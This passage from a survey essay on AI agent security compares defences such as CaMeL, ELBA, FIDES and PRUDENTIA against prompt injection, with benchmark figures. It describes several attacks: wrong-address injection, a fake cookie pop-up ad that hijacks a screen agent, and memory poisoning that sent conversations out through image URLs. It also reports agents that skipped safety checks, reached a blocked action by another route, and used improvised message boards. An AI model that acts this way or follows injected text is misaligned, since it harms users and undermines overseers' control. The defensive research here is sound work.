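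*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much each input affects the agent's actions, for example by removing the input and rerunning the agent. Such reruns also help investigators find causes. Measuring influence this way would allow narrower labels, but it would replace a guarantee with an estimate, and an attacker could look for inputs whose influence the estimate misses. A more established solution is to keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

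### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes this approach. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two language models with different privileges. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A *planner* model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program for the whole task.
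2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks a *quarantined* model, which has no tools, to extract it.
4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, together with its source and its permitted readers. The planner never sees the answer.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or refuses the call.

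In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, the program reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the planner wrote it before any messages were read. But the attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The policy is meant to catch this, and it can block messages to any address that came from an untrusted source. Bob's real address came from the same source, however, so the policy would also block the message when the address is correct.

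These precautions make an agent safer but less useful. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published results with its own tests of an undefended agent. Both sets of results come from GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

| Measure | Undefended agent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
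| Tasks completed during an attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Successful attacks | 57.7% | 0% |

CaMeL completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent during attacks, probably because the attacks diverted the undefended agent from its work. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. A much simpler defence in the same comparison uses a language model to remove suspicious instructions from tool results. It stopped every attack and completed 74.1 per cent of tasks when there was no attack. It scored better than CaMeL but offers no guarantee, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues consider the benchmark's attacks weak.

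In more recent tests, *SecureClaw* (2026) also found a large loss in ordinary tasks completed. None of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, which lets the agent choose its next step after seeing the last result, completed 59 of the 97.

Better models don't seem to remove the problem. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tested CaMeL and their own system, ELBA, with four 2026 models on AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks. The ranges show the fewest and the most tasks any model completed.

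| System | Policies switched on | Policies switched off |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 4–6 | 13–17 |
| ELBA | 8–10 | 14–18 |

CaMeL still plans before it reads when its policies are off, so most of the loss in this test came from the policies, not from planning in advance. The two systems use different policies, so the comparison is less exact. The set of tasks is also small, though with policies on, ELBA kept its lead when the researchers added attacks.

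Other successors address specific weaknesses in CaMeL. CaMeL checks its policies one tool call at a time, so a plan that omits a required approval fails only when it reaches the forbidden step. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If the plan could break a rule, it returns an example of how, so that the planner can repair the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL's design to several agents, where an injection hidden in a database could otherwise spread from one agent to another.

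Borrowing one part of CaMeL's design may not be enough. *INFUSE* (2026) took the principle of basing permissions only on the user's request and applied it as a check on shell commands. The check made no measurable difference to whether attacks succeeded, although the paper limits this finding to its own adaptation.

### Guarantees for any model

In Zhou and colleagues' main comparison, all four models resisted every attack even without policies. The models may have been robust or the attacks weak, so the researchers simulated the worst case by replacing an agent's task with the text it read whenever that text contained an attacker's instruction. Without policies, 16 to 42 per cent of the attacks then succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none succeeded once the researchers had discounted 29 of 2,940 runs that the benchmark scored wrongly.

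ELBA can offer this protection because its agents act only by writing programs in Haskell, and before a program runs, Haskell checks what kinds of effect it can have. For example, Zhou and colleagues built an agent that compiles bibliographies and must never invent a reference. The agent can write to the bibliography file only through a function that accepts entries of type `Trusted`, and it can get such entries only by fetching them from a bibliographic database. If the model writes a program that makes up an entry, the check fails and the program never runs. In a test on 100 topics, an ordinary agent got the details of 19 of 1,002 references wrong, while ELBA's agent got none of 925 wrong.

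Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's checks guarantee for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call a language model. The proof treats the model as an arbitrary function from prompts to programs, so it applies whether the model is helpful, broken or malicious. The proof doesn't show that the property is the right one to enforce, since an agent limited to genuine references can still choose irrelevant ones.

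Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves a similar result about leaks. Strict noninterference would block even the replies a calendar assistant is meant to send to strangers, so Dongol compares the assistant with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if injecting instructions into it lets an attacker learn only what they could also have learnt from the reference agent.

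Dongol's main theorem is that an agent is relatively secure, whatever plan it follows, if a monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could make the agent use. The monitor must do this no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text. The timing matters because an agent that can still send messages after reading a stranger's email can follow an injected instruction to send private data before the monitor withdraws that ability.

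The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the model's decision about when to obey doesn't depend on the secrets. The attacker can see the content and order of messages but not their timing. Dongol also leaves out attacks that do damage without revealing anything, so the agent in the deleted-table case could be relatively secure and still cause the deletion. An agent that loses its email tool after reading an email can't reply. The criterion doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too.

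### The cut between model and harness

All these designs need something outside the model to enforce the rules. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (April 2026), which compares agents with brains, calls the line between a learned model and its engineered harness the *Cartesian cut*, after Descartes's division between mind and body. This line lies inside the agent, whereas the one in AIXI separates the whole agent from its environment.

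In a language-model agent, the model and the harness are connected only by the text that passes between them, and the harness holds the permissions, stored memory and stopping rules. Developers can therefore log that text, restrict the tools and limit how often the agent uses them without retraining the model. In a brain, by contrast, the parts that predict are densely connected to the parts that move muscles and store memories.

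The narrow connection has drawbacks. Small changes in how the harness formats a prompt or describes a tool can change the agent's behaviour considerably, so a minor update may invalidate earlier tests of the agent. The text that crosses the cut may also be less informative than it looks, because a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

The paper compares three paths that designers could take from here.

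| Path | Where control lies | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Mostly with people and institutions | The system can plan, check and forecast without lasting power to act | People may rely on bad advice or stop checking it |
| Cartesian agents | Shared between model and harness | They are quick to build and easy to log and restrict | Errors build up over long tasks, and small changes of format matter |
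| Integrated agents | Mostly inside the learned system | They should cope better when conditions change quickly | People find them harder to restrict or audit |

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that designers will drift towards the third path unless something pushes them away from it. When developers train a model on long tasks with tools, the model learns when to stop, what to record and how to recover from errors, all of which the harness used to control. The harness may look the same afterwards but control less. The OpenAI agents' habit of using improvised message boards, which training may have reinforced, is a possible example.

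The paper predicts this drift but doesn't measure it. It also groups together two kinds of control that can exist separately. A model may learn to make all the decisions about a task while a separate program still determines which files it can open. The action boundary then remains in place, though the overseer has less to inspect. The overseer would lose even more with a robot whose network turns camera images directly into motor signals. A safety circuit could still cap the robot's speed, but there would be no list of tool calls showing what it was about to do.

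### Lines drawn by law and by consequence

Institutions usually set the boundary by definition. Under NIST's rule, the boundary contains whatever an official is to authorise, which has the advantage of making a named person answerable for everything inside it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Its preamble adds that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

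The Act's definition rules out the narrowest of the four lines in the deleted-table case, which encloses only the model. It leaves the other three open because it covers whether a product counts as an AI system without specifying which neighbouring programs belong to it. The build job follows fixed rules and infers nothing, so it would probably not count as an AI system by itself, but the definition doesn't settle whether it is part of one.

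A company can also set a boundary between actions the agent may take on its own and actions a person must approve. Wang, Li and Tian examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what an agent can reach, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 accepted written policies. None asked users to label data as trusted or untrusted, although researchers have written a good deal about such labels.

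Microsoft currently lets its Azure agent read freely, requires approval for any change, and forbids deletion. The company considers this rule safe but crude, because it treats restarting a spare test machine the same as restarting a critical server. Microsoft is building a guard outside the agent that rates each action by the operation, its target and the evidence for it.

An agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead. It had permission to shut the machine down, but not enough evidence that doing so was safe.

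Human approval also gives more protection when it covers an exact message. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply to an email, and the approval allows the agent to send one message. An injected instruction can use that approval to send her private data instead. If she approves the exact text and recipient, the monitor refuses any other message. An attacker who can see when messages are sent can still learn a little, because an injected message goes out early if the private data happens to match the approved reply.

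Exact approvals mean more questions, and people tire of answering them. Wang, Li and Tian compare this with browser security warnings, more than 90 per cent of which users clicked through without reading. Labels can reduce the number of questions by showing which actions already comply with the policy. Kolluri and colleagues counted how many AgentDojo tasks an agent using the o3-mini model could complete without any approval:

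| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Uses labels and asks only when a rule would block the action | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text from the planner | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA, which also knows the rules and plans around them | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA, Kolluri and colleagues' design, can also ask a person to endorse a document instead of approving each action that depends on it. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. This saves time, but the person has to read the document carefully. A developer who endorsed the page of setup advice in the deleted-table case would also have endorsed its command for clearing out old data.

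A three-tier rule like Microsoft's might not have saved the table either. The agent only saved a file, so the developer would have had to approve a change that looked routine. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a check on a tool call should combine a record of who delegated authority to whom with a record of where the relevant content came from. Here the first record would lead to the developer and the second to a stranger's web page, which might have prompted a closer look. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting the combined effect of many permitted calls one of the main unsolved problems.

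### Risk on the other side of the line

There is good evidence that a boundary someone has simply chosen can move risk outside it without reducing that risk, which is the obvious objection to such a boundary. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a program with branches for everything it expects might appear. These programs were about four times as long as those for AgentDojo and made about eight times as many tool calls. The system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models.

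An attacker can't add a step to such a program but can influence which branch it takes. Most of the programs deal with cookie pop-ups, so Foerster and colleagues hid a fake one in an advertisement. The model that reads the screen reported a cookie pop-up, the program clicked on it, and the agent arrived at the attacker's website, using only actions the planner had written. CaMeL usually counters this kind of attack with policies on the data, but these are hard to write for a click, which can do almost anything depending on what is under the pointer.

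Risk can also cross the boundary when text stored in one run is used in a later one. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES erases its labels when a run ends. If the coding agent in the deleted-table case had used FIDES, the configuration file could have been labeled "untrusted" all afternoon and lost that label by two in the morning. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real attack in which a malicious document planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker, hidden in the addresses of invisible images.

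Defenders of designed boundaries can reply that a limit on effects doesn't depend on any theory of the agent. Zhou and colleagues' proof holds for any model, and a database that blocks deletions from the build job's account blocks them whether the command came from the model, the web page or a careless colleague. In the deleted-table case, the limit would have worked under any of the four lines, so nobody would have had to choose between them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that such limits can be tightened safely because, if everything else stays the same, removing a permission never allows an action the policy used to forbid.

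This reply is convincing for effects that somebody has listed and that must pass through a point the company controls. It is also a reason to put the limit as close as possible to what it protects. Microsoft found that when an action was blocked in one tool, its agent could still reach it by another route that skipped the check. A rule at the database covers every route to the table, including those nobody has thought of.

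The reply is much weaker for effects that have no such point. A bounded service that only gives advice can still lead people to make bad decisions, and no permission setting separates good advice from bad. Limiting effects also doesn't help much with attribution, because a refused deletion is as hard to trace back to the web page as a completed one.
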